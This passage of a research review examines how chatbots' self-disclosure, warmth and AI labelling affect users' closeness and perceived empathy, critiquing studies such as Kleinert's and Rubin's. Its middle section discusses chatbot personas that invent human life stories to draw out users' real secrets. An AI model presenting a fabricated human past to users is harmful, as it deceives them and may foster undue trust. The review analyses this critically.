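Oh and colleagues also used a language model to grade each turn, then calculated how often users made a deep disclosure in their next message.

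| Chatbot | After a deep disclosure by the chatbot | After any other chatbot turn |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | Too few to estimate | 38% |
| Generic disclosure | 43% | 45% |
| Matched persona | 62% | 25% |

With generic disclosure, users opened up about equally often whether or not the chatbot had just disclosed something deep. Users of the matched persona opened up much more often after it had done so, which Oh and colleagues interpret as stronger reciprocity. However, part of this gap comes from how rarely they opened up when the persona wasn't disclosing anything deep. The rate was 25%, lower than among users of the chatbot with no persona. The persona may have concentrated deep disclosures in certain parts of the conversation without increasing their total number. For instance, users and the persona might have talked about discouragement for a while and then about job applications,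 with both becoming more or less personal as the subject changed.

Other factors could also explain the rapport scores. Only the third group chose whom they talked to, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may have made the conversation feel more relevant. The persona's story also included how it had solved the problem, so it offered advice as well as company. To isolate the effect of disclosure, another group would have to hear the same story about somebody else.

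Users had just picked the character from a list of five, so they can hardly have thought that a real person was confiding in them, which makes the trust explanation unlikely here. It seems more likely that the chatbot gave users a relevant example of what they might say about their own situation, and that this led to both the rapport and the disclosures that followed.

### An invented life

A chatbot's stories about its childhood or heartbreak are fiction, so telling them reveals nothing about the chatbot and puts it at no risk. The designer's colleague could lose some respect by confessing and has only one past to tell, whereas Oh and colleagues' system produced five for each user in a single session. Language models can also disclose a great deal, and in Kleinert's experiment the AI disclosed more than the human partners did.

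The objection is about fairness as well as truth, because someone who follows the rule of exchange trades a real secret for a made-up one, and the real secret goes to the company that runs the chatbot. Aylett (2023), in *Embodied conversational agents*, asks whether such systems should encourage people to disclose sensitive information at all, and whether designers should consider how vulnerable their users are. Aylett also cites Fisk's warning about promoting robots as companions or substitute carers, on the grounds that robots cannot have emotions.

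Aylett also raises the opposing view, asking whether a deception matters if it achieves a positive outcome. A listener may benefit from a story even if it is untrue. Readers can find comfort in a novel whose narrator shares their troubles, and a worried graduate can learn from an invented graduate's story that early rejections are common. Even the human evidence for reciprocity relies partly on pretence, because the partner in Jiang and colleagues' experiment was following a script. But the students believed they were talking to a fellow participant, and the researchers discarded the data of five who became suspicious. The experiment therefore shows that a scripted disclosure can prompt reciprocity, but not whether it still does when the listener knows it is scripted.

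*What Kind of Stories Should a Virtual Human Swap?* (Nasihati Gilani, Sheetz and colleagues, 2016) compared an invented human past with one that suited a machine. Sixty people each swapped stories with two characters, one who told stories about himself and one who told them about an acquaintance. The characters answered icebreaker questions with stories that the researchers had prepared. When asked about meeting a celebrity, the human version described queuing at college for the autograph of the football player Hines Ward. The machine version said that it had talked to Ward and couldn't get an autograph, but still had the conversation logs.

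People said they shared more personal information with the character who talked about himself (3.92 out of 5, compared with 3.65), and they found him more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.55). They also felt slightly more rapport with him, but only when he had a human past. Characters with an invented human life did not seem detectably less trustworthy than those with a machine's life. Nasihati Gilani and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which users of a virtual health counsellor enjoyed its stories more when it told them as its own, and did not rate it as significantly more dishonest.

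These results count against the idea that people always recoil from a machine that claims a human past, but they don't show that the fiction does no harm. Only 20 people heard each version of the characters in the 2016 experiment, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust. People's behavior also changed less than their self-reports did, and they were no more likely to tell a story of their own to one version than to another.

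A lack of complaints doesn't settle the ethical question either, because people who believe a false story have no reason to complain about it. How much the truth matters depends on what they gained from the story. The graduate can learn that the narrator never existed and still keep the advice and the sense that the problem is common, but someone who felt trusted would lose that feeling, because nobody had trusted them with anything. Oh and colleagues consider career advice less risky than clinical support, and warn that in mental health or trauma care, a persona with invented experiences like the user's could create undue trust and discourage people from seeking professional help.

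Some people do notice that a chatbot has nothing real to disclose. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), participants worked on tasks with a robot that talked about its supposed past conversations with other people. One ignored its questions about hobbies and favourite colours because "it just didn't feel genuine", explaining that people mention their own favourite colour in the hope of hearing the other person's. Another asked the robot about itself and felt that it deflected the question, and a third found it funny when the robot talked about itself.

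Another participant seemed to want to know more about the robot as a machine, and remarked that it hadn't shared much about itself apart from how many ways it could move. This suggests that a chatbot could disclose more honestly by describing what it is, or by passing on other people's experiences and saying whose they are. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, the counsellor with a robot's picture inspired the most intimacy when it talked about other students' troubles instead of claiming them as its own. In the 2016 experiment, telling stories about others lowered rapport, but only by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

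## Closeness after one conversation with an AI or a person

Most of the experiments so far measured what people told a chatbot or what they thought of it. Kleinert and four colleagues measured how close people felt to their partner after a text version of Fast Friends. They tested all four combinations of who wrote the partner's replies (a person or an AI) and how the partner was labelled (as a person or an AI).

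### Fast Friends with prewritten partners

The experiment ran online in spring 2024 with 492 students in Germany, aged 18 to 35. Each student answered three warm-up questions about their name, home and degree subject, then eight more, and read their partner's answer after each one. The deep-talk questions included what they were most proud of and when they had last cried. The small-talk questions included their favourite season and what flavour of ice cream they would invent.

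The students had no live partner. The software kept them waiting for 50 seconds while it supposedly found one, and later added random pauses to make the exchange seem live. Some students read replies from six people, whom the researchers had picked at random from 20 who answered the same questions in a laboratory. The others read replies from PaLM 2, a language model that Google's Bard chatbot ran on. From a one-sentence prompt with no mention of warmth or openness, PaLM 2 generated six fictional 25-year-old students and their answers. The model was already dated when the paper came out in 2026, so the results may understate what current models can do.

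Students rated their closeness on a nine-picture version of the circles scale. In the first study, all 322 students believed that their partner was human. After deep talk, closeness averaged 4.48 with the AI's replies and 3.85 with the human replies (p = .028), a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations. After small talk, closeness was higher with the human replies, 4.33 against 3.82, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .091). The second study used only deep talk and compared 170 new students, who were told that their partner was an AI, with the 164 deep-talk students from the first study. Closeness averaged 3.72 under the AI label and 4.17 under the human label, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation (p = .028).

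Kleinert and colleagues had predicted that human replies would produce more closeness than AI replies, especially in deep talk, because people widely regard emotion as uniquely human. They found no sign of this. They had also predicted that deep talk would produce more closeness than small talk, but the difference was not statistically significant (4.17 against 4.06, p = .518). This second result weakens the experiment as a test of Fast Friends, because the main finding for the original procedure was that it produced more closeness than small talk.

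Changes to the procedure may explain why deep talk had little advantage over small talk online. The online version took 15 minutes instead of 45, and the researchers wrote its small-talk questions to be engaging. They also left out every question that required partners to react to each other and any that might upset someone. The original pairs told each other what they liked about one another and discussed a personal problem. If those tasks produced much of the closeness, removing them would have weakened the effect of deep talk.

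### "Only when labelled as human"

The paper's title says that AI outperforms humans "but only when labelled as human". In the deep-talk groups, average closeness was 0.63 points higher with AI replies than with human replies under the human label, and about 0.05 points higher under the AI label. The paper reports the averages under the human label, which were 3.85 for human replies and 4.48 for AI replies. The averages under the AI label follow from the overall averages across both labels, which were 3.77 for human replies and 4.11 for AI replies. Since the groups were roughly equal in size, closeness under the AI label must have averaged about 3.69 with human replies and 3.74 with AI replies.

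The AI replies' advantage was significant under the human label but not under the AI label, which doesn't establish that the label changed the advantage. The direct test of that, the interaction between source and label, was not significant (p = .155). By a rough calculation from the published figures, the gaps under the two labels differ by 0.58 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about -0.2 to 1.35. The gap under the AI label could be anywhere from half a point in favour of the human replies to 0.6 points in favour of the AI's, which is almost as large as the gap under the human label.

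The title is therefore stronger than the evidence. The AI label lowered closeness on average, and the AI's replies produced detectably more closeness than the human ones only under the human label. It is still unclear whether the AI label removes that lead. The same four averages suggest that the AI label lowered closeness by 0.74 points for the AI's replies and by 0.16 for the human ones. This difference is the same interaction described the other way round, so it is just as uncertain. It may not need explaining by the idea that PaLM 2's replies were more emotional and that people discount emotion from a machine.

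A less obvious problem with the AI's lead is that groups with the same label started from different levels of closeness. Students had also rated their closeness after the warm-up questions, and these ratings should have matched because everyone read the same AI-written warm-up answers, whoever wrote the later replies. Subtracting the published gains from the final averages shows that the starting averages differed.

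| Conversation and label | Source of replies | Closeness after warm-up | Final closeness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep talk, human label | People | 2.78 | 3.85 | 1.07 |
| Deep talk, human label | PaLM 2 | 3.15 | 4.48 | 1.33 |
| Deep talk, AI label | People | 2.66 | 3.69 | 1.03 |
| Deep talk, AI label | PaLM 2 | 2.72 | 3.74 | 1.02 |
| Small talk, human label | People | 3.20 | 4.33 | 1.13 |
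| Small talk, human label | PaLM 2 | 2.83 | 3.82 | 0.99 |

In deep talk under the human label, students who were about to read the AI's replies already felt 0.37 points closer to their partner than those who were about to read human replies. This difference can only be chance, since both groups had read the same things up to then, yet it makes up more than half of the AI's final lead of 0.63. In small talk, the students who were about to read human replies started 0.37 points ahead, also by chance. In deep talk, closeness rose by 1.33 points with the AI's replies and 1.07 with human replies. That difference is much smaller than the one in the final ratings and, by a rough calculation, is not significant.

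Kleinert and colleagues had preregistered the final ratings as their measure. They argue that the first ratings already reflect students' impressions of the partner, including their attitudes towards AI, so subtracting them would remove part of what they were studying. This is a good reason when comparing labels, which students knew from the start, but a much weaker one when comparing sources, which made no difference until after the first rating. The researchers also tested whether the gains were equivalent, combining deep talk and small talk under the human label, and found that AI and human replies increased closeness by practically the same amount. The results therefore support calling AI "as good as" humans at creating closeness more than saying it "outperforms" them.

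The AI label seems to have lowered students' initial closeness more than it reduced their later gains. Closeness rose by an average of 1.21 points among students who believed their partner was human and 1.03 among those who believed it was an AI. About 0.27 of the final 0.45-point gap between the groups was present before the first deep question. However, small talk raised closeness about as much as deep talk did, so any pleasant exchange may produce similar gains.

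### What prewritten replies can test

Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to self-disclosure. They measured disclosure with software that counts words about the self, emotions and social life, such as "I", "cry" and "family", as a share of all words. The AI's replies scored 38.0 and the human ones 32.3, though they were similar in length. But this comparison used only 12 sets of replies, six from each source.

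A high score on this measure doesn't guarantee a deep disclosure. When asked what she was most grateful for, one of PaLM 2's characters named her family and friends, who "are always there for me", an answer almost any student could have given. One of the human partners revealed far more when asked what she would change about her upbringing. She wished that both her parents had gone to therapy before having children. But the AI's characters revealed more on the question about crying. Kleinert and colleagues published every reply, and all six characters explained what had made them cry, for example telling a mother about a breakup, while three of the six people gave no reason.

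The people had reasons to hold back. They were aiming to answer each question within 90 seconds, and they expected someone else in the same room to read their answers. As Kleinert and colleagues point out, an AI has nothing to protect. If this explains the AI's higher score, the experiment compared cautious strangers with fictional characters who had no reason for caution, and it can't show how the AI would compare with someone trying to make a friend.

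Students felt closer to partners whose replies scored higher on disclosure, with a correlation of 0.24. This is weak evidence that disclosure caused the closeness. The AI's replies generally scored higher, so anything else that set them apart, such as their constant cheerfulness, would probably correlate with closeness too. The researchers did not run a formal mediation test. Students' own disclosure was not reliably linked to how close they felt (p = .139), although the researchers state in their discussion that it was. Students disclosed slightly more when their partner's replies scored higher, which is consistent with reciprocity.

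A prewritten reply can't respond to anyone, which is the more important limitation for the intimacy process model. A student who wrote about a dying grandparent would next read the same lines about passing an exam as a student who wrote about a holiday. The designer's colleague could mention three designs that had gone into production, but a prewritten partner can't refer to anything the designer has said. Kleinert and colleagues therefore tested exchanges of disclosures with responsiveness largely absent. Closeness still rose, which suggests that people don't need a tailored reply to feel somewhat closer. Participants may also have imagined that the partner was responding to them, but the researchers didn't ask about this.

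The evidence is also limited to feelings. The researchers had planned to measure trust with a game in which students could send their partner real money. Almost half of the students sent the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the groups, so the researchers dropped the measure.

### A matchmaking study with no label effect

*10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labelling a match as a person or an AI made a difference in a romantic setting, and reported no significant effect. The researchers told participants in Germany and Canada that the study was a trial of a new matchmaking algorithm. Participants wrote answers to ten Fast Friends questions, were told that their match was either a person or an AI, and then read the match's answers to the same questions. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written all of the matches' answers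 in advance. The analysis included 307 people.

*10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT*, the study's 2025 preprint, reports that people felt slightly closer to a match they thought was human (an average of 4.11 on the seven-picture circles scale) than to one they thought was an AI (3.85). The gap was about 0.16 standard deviations and not statistically significant. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment it was about 0.24, just large enough to be significant. Each estimate could be off by more than 0.2 in either direction, so the two studies' results are compatible.

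The main test in the matchmaking study also adjusted for how much people liked the match's answers, which makes the result hard to interpret because the label may have affected the liking. People rated the same answers 5.39 on average when they thought a person had written them and 5.09 when they thought an AI had. Each extra point of liking went with about one extra point of closeness, so the 0.30-point difference in liking is enough to account for the whole 0.26-point difference in closeness. The adjusted test therefore shows only that the label had no detectable effect on closeness beyond making people like the answers less.

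Szczuka and colleagues removed 192 of their 543 recruits for misidentifying whether their match was a human or an AI. Removing them makes sense, since a label can't affect people who haven't taken it in. But some may have misidentified their match because of how the answers read. The exclusions would then have removed people who found a supposed human's answers robotic or a supposed AI's answers strikingly human. That would tend to exaggerate the label's effect, so the exclusions probably don't explain why the gap was small.

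### Sharing good news

In both of these experiments, the partner's replies ignored what the participant had written. In the first two studies in *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?* (Folk, Yu and Dunn, 2024), the partner responded to good news that the participant shared. The 801 participants across the two studies believed their partner was either a chatbot or a human, and the partner was either supportive or less supportive. Participants' feelings afterwards depended on how supportive the partner was, but not detectably on whether they thought it was human.

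These experiments come from an earlier period. *Is a good bot better than a mediocre human?* (Folk, 2021) reported similar studies before ChatGPT existed, and researchers most likely prepared the "chatbot's" replies themselves. In a later study by Folk and colleagues, 201 participants felt more socially connected after a supportive conversation with the real ChatGPT than after one with a less supportive human. This comparison favours the chatbot by design, but it shows that a person's response style can outweigh the advantage of being human.

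Good news is also an easier case than a confession. Someone who announces a promotion mainly wants the listener to be pleased, and risks little by sharing it. The designer who admits to feeling like a fraud needs the listener to understand something difficult and not think less of them for it. Labeling the listener as an AI or a person might therefore matter for a confession even if it makes no difference when someone shares good news.

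### Why the label matters in some experiments

Chance and statistical adjustment explain much of the apparent conflict between the two Fast Friends studies. Researchers have also offered some psychological explanations and tested them to varying degrees.

Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people make less effort with an AI. Students wrote about 182 words when they thought their partner was an AI and 198 when they thought it was human, and those who wrote more felt closer. This explanation fits the matchmaking study, in which the label could not have affected effort because people finished writing before they learned what their match was. But people may also write more because they feel closer. And if over half of the gap in closeness between the two labels was present before the deep questions, shorter answers to those questions can't explain all of it.

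The explanation with the best experimental support is that people object when a machine claims to be too human. Folk and colleagues found in a final study of 401 people that the benefits of talking to a chatbot, relative to a human, may shrink when the chatbot claims too much humanity. A chatbot can congratulate someone on a promotion without claiming a life of its own, but PaLM 2's characters talked about little besides their own lives. One said it had climbed Kilimanjaro, and another said it had cried over a sad book. Students who saw the AI label knew that these claims came from a machine. Jang and colleagues' counsellor with a robot's picture also inspired less intimacy when it claimed to have troubles of its own. The explanation fits the matchmaking study less well, because the AI there also answered deeply personal questions about itself, yet the label effect was small.

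*When, why and for whom do social chatbots provide feelings of social connection* (Folk, 2025) treats self-disclosure and expressed empathy as two separate human behaviours that people might object to in a chatbot. If people object only to a chatbot's stories about itself, a designer can leave those stories out, since the intimacy process model doesn't require them.

The label may also matter more to some people than to others. Kleinert and colleagues found that students who cared more about the welfare of people and nature felt closer to partners they thought were human, but not to those they thought were AI. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = .043) and comes from one of several exploratory tests. If the difference holds up, it could help explain why samples disagree.

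Another possibility is that the label matters most when the partner's replies give people little else to judge the partner by. The desert-survival experiment used scripted replies and found that the label had a large effect on how people behaved. In the experiments by Ho and Hu, the partner responded to what participants said, and the label had little effect on how much better participants felt. These studies measured different outcomes, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would give everyone the same questions and vary both the label and whether the replies respond to what the participant says.

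### When the chatbot can respond

Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026), in *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, tested responsiveness with chatbots that replied live. In their first experiment, 163 participants in Italy each chatted for eight minutes about anything they liked. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to be warm, empathetic and human-like, instructed another to be factual and avoid emotional language, and left a third on its default settings. Participants felt closer to the warm version than to the other two, and found it more empathic and more human-like. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, the default version did about as well as the factual one, so the higher ratings came from the warm instructions.

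The second experiment, with 158 people, also varied the depth of the conversation. The chatbot asked either small-talk questions or personal ones adapted from Fast Friends, and replied in either the warm or the factual style. The warm style again increased closeness. Deeper questions increased it only indirectly, in steps that closely match the intimacy process model. They led people to disclose more, people who disclosed more perceived the chatbot as more responsive, and those who perceived it as more responsive felt closer to it.

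This may help explain why deep talk had no advantage in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment. If depth works by giving a listener more to respond to, it should have little effect when the listener can't respond. In Aron and colleagues' study, students sat opposite a live partner, so deeper questions gave the partner more chances to show understanding. This explanation accounts for both results, though neither study tested it directly.

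The warm style combined several qualities, and *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) separates some of them. People felt closer to a language model when it was warmer, more competent or more empathic. The difference in closeness between the lowest and highest levels was 0.76 points for warmth, 0.41 for competence, 0.27 for affective empathy (sharing feelings) and 0.24 for cognitive empathy (understanding feelings). The researchers varied empathy separately from warmth and competence, so these differences are only roughly comparable. Competence may matter because people need a listener to grasp what they said before they can feel understood.

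Similarity, like warmth, can draw people to a chatbot. In the experiments by Castiello and colleagues, the participants who preferred a model with traits like their own may have felt that it understood them, but similarity can also be appealing for its own sake. The intimacy process model doesn't cover the appeal of similarity itself.

### Which steps of the intimacy process hold

The model's first step, in which an invitation leads to disclosure, has good support. Telari and colleagues randomly assigned people to deeper or shallower questions from an open chatbot, and people disclosed more in response to the deeper ones, as earlier work on chatbots that ask questions would suggest.

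The effect of the reply also has good support. In both of Telari and colleagues' experiments, random assignment to a warm or factual chatbot changed how close people felt. Folk and colleagues found that supportive replies improved people's feelings under both labels. The warm chatbot was also told to be human-like, so it is less certain that the responsiveness of its replies caused the whole effect.

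The evidence that feeling understood makes people feel close is weaker, because it comes from a mediation analysis and researchers can't randomly assign people to feel understood. Someone who enjoyed the conversation might rate the chatbot as responsive and also report feeling close to it, without one feeling causing the other. An experiment could test this more directly by giving everyone the same sympathetic reply and telling some of them that the chatbot sends it to every user. If those people felt both less understood and less close, the evidence for the model would be much stronger.

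Fast Friends also relies on disclosure by the partner, but the evidence that this increases closeness is mixed. When people think the partner is human, Kleinert and colleagues' correlation suggests that it does. When the partner was labelled as an AI, the more disclosing replies had no detectable advantage, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

These results also don't show that closeness to a chatbot grows as much as closeness to a person does. Telari and colleagues had no human partner for comparison, and Kleinert and colleagues used a fixed set of answers for the human partners. A fair comparison would need a live person who could respond as freely as the chatbot. Even that would measure only one side of the relationship with the chatbot, because only the human participant can fill in the questionnaire.

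## How empathic AI replies seem, with and without the AI label

In the intimacy process model, closeness depends on how the discloser interprets a reply. People usually rate AI-written replies as more empathic than human-written ones, but they rate the same reply as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it. Both findings can be true because the AI label can lower the rating of a reply even when its wording seems more empathic.

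### Both effects in one experiment

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, measured both the effect of who wrote an answer and the effect of who readers were told wrote it. They used 65 medical questions posted on the Reddit forum AskDocs, each with one answer from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 people in the United States read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5. The researchers told some of them that a physician had written the answer and others that a chatbot had, regardless of who actually wrote it.

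| | Label: a physician | Label: a chatbot | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source: a physician** | 2.58 | 2.33 | 0.25 |
| **Source: ChatGPT** | 3.65 | 3.30 | 0.35 |
| **Effect of the wording** | 1.07 | 0.97 | |

ChatGPT's replies were rated about a point higher for empathy than the physicians' replies under either label. Labeling a reply as a chatbot's lowered its rating by about a third of a point or less, regardless of who wrote it. The label lowered ChatGPT's ratings slightly more than the physicians', but that difference could easily be chance. Ratings of quality, trust and liking followed the same pattern. The researchers would have concluded that AI is better at expressing empathy if they had used only the physician label, and that people prefer empathy from a human if they had used only ChatGPT's answers.

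The experiment is better evidence about wording than about labels. Of 2,484 recruits, more than a thousand failed checks on their attention, their summary of the question or their memory of the supposed author. The final sample had 978 people under the physician label and 476 under the chatbot label. Random assignment normally produces groups of similar size, so the checks probably removed more people from the chatbot-label groups, and those who remained may have differed from the rest. The size of the wording effect is less certain than its direction. In a separate comparison, the paper reports an average of 3.25 for ChatGPT's answers, which is lower than both of ChatGPT's averages in the table.

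### What AI replies do differently

Ruben and colleagues took their material from an influential early study, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023). Ayers, Poliak and colleagues collected 195 AskDocs questions that a verified physician had answered and put them to ChatGPT in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. Three health professionals judged each pair of answers without being told who wrote which. According to the abstract, as quoted by Healthcare Economist, they preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of evaluations and rated 45.1% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

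Length is an obvious explanation for the chatbot's higher scores. According to ScienceAlert, its answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52, and readers may take a longer answer as a sign of more effort. But Ayers and colleagues found that the chatbot still scored higher than the longest physician answers, so length is probably only part of the explanation.

Ruben and colleagues had 11 research assistants code the answers for other differences. The assistants did not know that a chatbot had written any of them. The biggest difference was that the physicians seemed more rushed, scoring 2.42 on a three-point scale compared with 1.11 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT also used more collaborative language, showed more signs of listening to the particular patient, and acknowledged the patient's feelings more often. The two used equal amounts of medical jargon.

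One question came from a 28-year-old terrified of having an undiagnosed heart defect after reading that untreated people live to 35 on average. ChatGPT said early on that it was "understandable that you are feeling anxious", explained the condition, and suggested trusting the cardiologist and perhaps seeing a mental health professional. The physician wrote "YOU are not a statistic" and pointed out that the figure applied only to people who never get treatment. ChatGPT acknowledged the fear more explicitly, but the physician addressed its cause, a difference that counting validating phrases would miss.

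Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, found that language models use much the same formula from one reply to the next. They divided supportive language into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating, giving advice and disclosing something similar about oneself, and marked the phrases that used each tactic in 3,265 replies from six models and 1,290 from people. The typical AI reply opens by paraphrasing the problem and validating the feeling, moves on to advice and information, and then alternates between encouragement and more advice. For example, a person whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm got a reply that began "I'm really sorry to hear that" and described the rage back to them. It said it was understandable to feel passionate about something they enjoyed, and later listed six strategies, from time limits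 to professional help.

The researchers developed this template on one set of replies, where it matched 83% to 90% of each model's replies and 40% of the human ones. A second set, with newer models and popular Reddit comments, was a fairer test. There it matched 60% to 83% of the AI replies and only 6% of the human ones. Perhaps people recognise the formula as what a supportive person is supposed to say. It also supplies two of the three parts of perceived responsiveness quite directly, since it validates the person and suggests understanding by paraphrasing what they said, as ELIZA already did crudely.

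In the first set, readers rated the three models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, and replies by freelancers with a background in psychology 3.71. The freelancers' replies averaged 234 words. One model matched that length and the other two averaged 147 and 166 words, so AI replies can seem more empathic without being longer.

None of the AI replies in the first set contained self-disclosure, while 17% of the freelancers' replies and 68% of the Reddit comments did. The designer's colleague admitted to having been sick before a client pitch, but an AI following the template would more likely say that many people feel anxious before showing their work, and then suggest breathing exercises. This fits earlier evidence that a chatbot can seem responsive without making up personal experiences.

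In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, attributes the quality of these replies to a "wisdom of the crowd" effect. When many people guess an animal's weight, their errors tend to cancel out, so the average guess is better than most individual ones. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and Thornton thinks they similarly average out the awkward or thoughtless parts of individual replies. The uniformity of AI replies supports this. Averaging probably isn't the only cause, though, because companies also train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly.

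### Better than trained listeners?

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared AI with stronger human competitors than physicians on Reddit, who are trained in medicine and are not there mainly to comfort strangers. Across four experiments, 556 participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. They rated how compassionate each reply was on a five-point scale.

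The human replies in the first two experiments came from the five most compassionate of ten online volunteers. In the first experiment, GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 without labels and the volunteers' averaged 3.50. The third experiment used replies from five trained responders at a crisis helpline in Toronto. They did no better against GPT-4, which led them by 0.83 points when participants didn't know who wrote each reply. GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones, which suggests that its formula works best for distress.

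In the second and third experiments, some participants saw truthful labels on both replies. With these labels, GPT-4's lead over the volunteers shrank from 0.65 to 0.27 points, and its lead over the crisis responders shrank from 0.83 to 0.38. GPT-4 still scored higher in every comparison. Since both replies had labels, participants could have rated the AI lower, the humans higher, or both.

The fourth experiment labelled every reply truthfully and measured the three parts of perceived responsiveness. GPT-4 scored higher than the crisis responders on understanding (3.23 to 2.99), validation (3.54 to 3.24) and caring (3.24 to 2.69). The lead in caring is surprising because participants knew that a machine had written GPT-4's replies. But they may have rated how caring the wording was without believing that the writer cared. Responsiveness statistically accounted for part of GPT-4's advantage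 in compassion, but ratings of responsiveness and compassion overlap so much in meaning that this is weak evidence about cause.

### What the AI label takes away

The raters in all of these experiments were onlookers, but Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) studied people who received replies about their own difficult situations, from either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another person. According to Neuroscience News' *AI vs. Human Empathy*, the researchers varied both the real author and the stated one, and the human authors had no training. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed that a reply came from an AI. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues' summary, people felt equally heard by Bing Chat and the human authors when both were labelled truthfully, so the benefit of Bing Chat's wording and the harm of the AI label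 roughly cancelled out.

People still rate replies as less empathic when they are labelled as AI-written, even with models newer than Bing Chat. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. In the main design, participants described an emotional experience and received an AI-written reply, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a person. People who thought a person had written it found it more empathic and supportive, and they reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The result held for short and long replies, for different language models and for repeated exchanges. Because an AI wrote all the replies, the studies measure the effect of the label and don't test whether a person would have written better ones.

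*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) reports that, in the original study, the label changed perceived empathy by 0.34 standard deviations and a measure of mutual warmth, energy and trust by 0.43. Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated the study with a newer Google model and analysed data from 272 people. Perceived empathy averaged 9.15 out of 10 under the human label and 8.46 under the AI label, a gap of 0.47 standard deviations. The replication suggests that the label effect is reliable, but both averages are very high, and most people who thought they were hearing from an AI still found its reply empathic.

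In Ho's and Hu's experiments, the AI label had little effect on how much better people felt after a conversation. The label may therefore reduce how empathic a listener seems more than it reduces the relief people get from talking.

### Understanding, sharing and caring

Rubin and colleagues also tested how the AI label affects ratings of different kinds of empathy. They instructed the AI to write replies that stressed understanding the person's feelings, sharing them, or caring about the person's welfare. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, people rated the understanding replies almost the same whether they were labeled as human or AI, but rated the sharing and caring replies as more empathic when they thought a person had written them.

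Research on mind perception would lead us to expect this. Anything that can read could accurately say "You seem worried that they will find you out," but only someone who can be hurt could truthfully say "It hurts me to hear that." Zhao's results are consistent with this, although Zhao asked people to rate three kinds of empathy in the same reply rather than varying the replies. The label clearly affected ratings of shared feeling and care, while its effect on ratings of understanding was smaller and could have been due to chance.

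*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found a much weaker label effect. Each person rated several pieces of advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending, written by GPT-4 or by online participants. In the first experiment, with 641 people, GPT-4's advice scored higher for understanding and for motivation to help, but not for seeming to share the friend's emotions. The label had no statistically significant effect on any rating.

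This result conflicts less with the earlier research than Festor and colleagues suggest. They used a strict threshold for significance, and all eight averages they compared were lower under the AI label than under the human one, by 0.04 to 0.22 points. They had also excluded 288 of their 931 recruits for misremembering the instructions, so even some who passed may have paid little attention to the label. The second experiment repeated the label on every page, and advice scored lower under the AI label for overall quality and for shared emotion (3.08 against 3.41). The drop in motivation to help was just short of significant. The label effect therefore seems to be real, but small enough to disappear when readers hardly notice the label.

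### Suspected help from an AI

People can also apply the AI label themselves. When Rubin and colleagues told participants that a person had written the reply, those who suspected that the person had used AI found it less empathic and supportive. The researchers neither prompted this suspicion nor assigned it at random, so some participants may have suspected AI because they found the reply hollow. Zhao saw a similar tendency in a smaller sample, but it was not statistically significant.

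In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) avoid this problem by controlling what people believe about the source. They showed about 1,050 people the same medical advice, credited to a human, an AI, or a human with help from an AI. Compared with the human label, people rated the advice 0.27 standard deviations less empathic under the AI label and 0.26 less under the mixed label, so crediting a human alongside the AI made almost no difference. Both AI labels also made the advice seem less reliable by a similar amount, though no harder to understand, so at least with medical advice the effect isn't specific to empathy.

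If the colleague had used a chatbot to polish a message to the designer, the wording might have improved, but the designer might have valued the message less after learning or even suspecting that AI was involved. As more people come to expect that others write with AI, messages written entirely by humans could become less effective too.

Rubin and colleagues then let participants choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a person, and many chose to wait. ScienceBlog's *People Prefer Human Empathy Over AI, Even When Identical* reports that they were willing to wait days or weeks, and that some would wait just for a person to read their story without replying. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted speed or were curious. Another study, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, found a similar preference for people, so ratings of empathy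 poorly predict whether people would rather seek it from a person or an AI.

### How large the two effects are

*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), describes two "dueling effects" in this research. People find AI replies more empathic than human ones, but labelling a reply as AI makes it seem less empathic. The review covered 23 studies, according to APS Observer's *Teaching*, and a companion paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, analysed the results statistically. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that AI replies seemed more empathic by an average of 0.54 standard deviations across 19 estimates, all of which favoured AI. Experiments by Rubin, Zhao and Reis suggest that the label lowers perceived empathy by roughly a quarter to a half of a standard deviation. The reviewers had worked on several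 of the major studies, including Rubin's and Ovsyannikova's, but other teams have found the same two effects.

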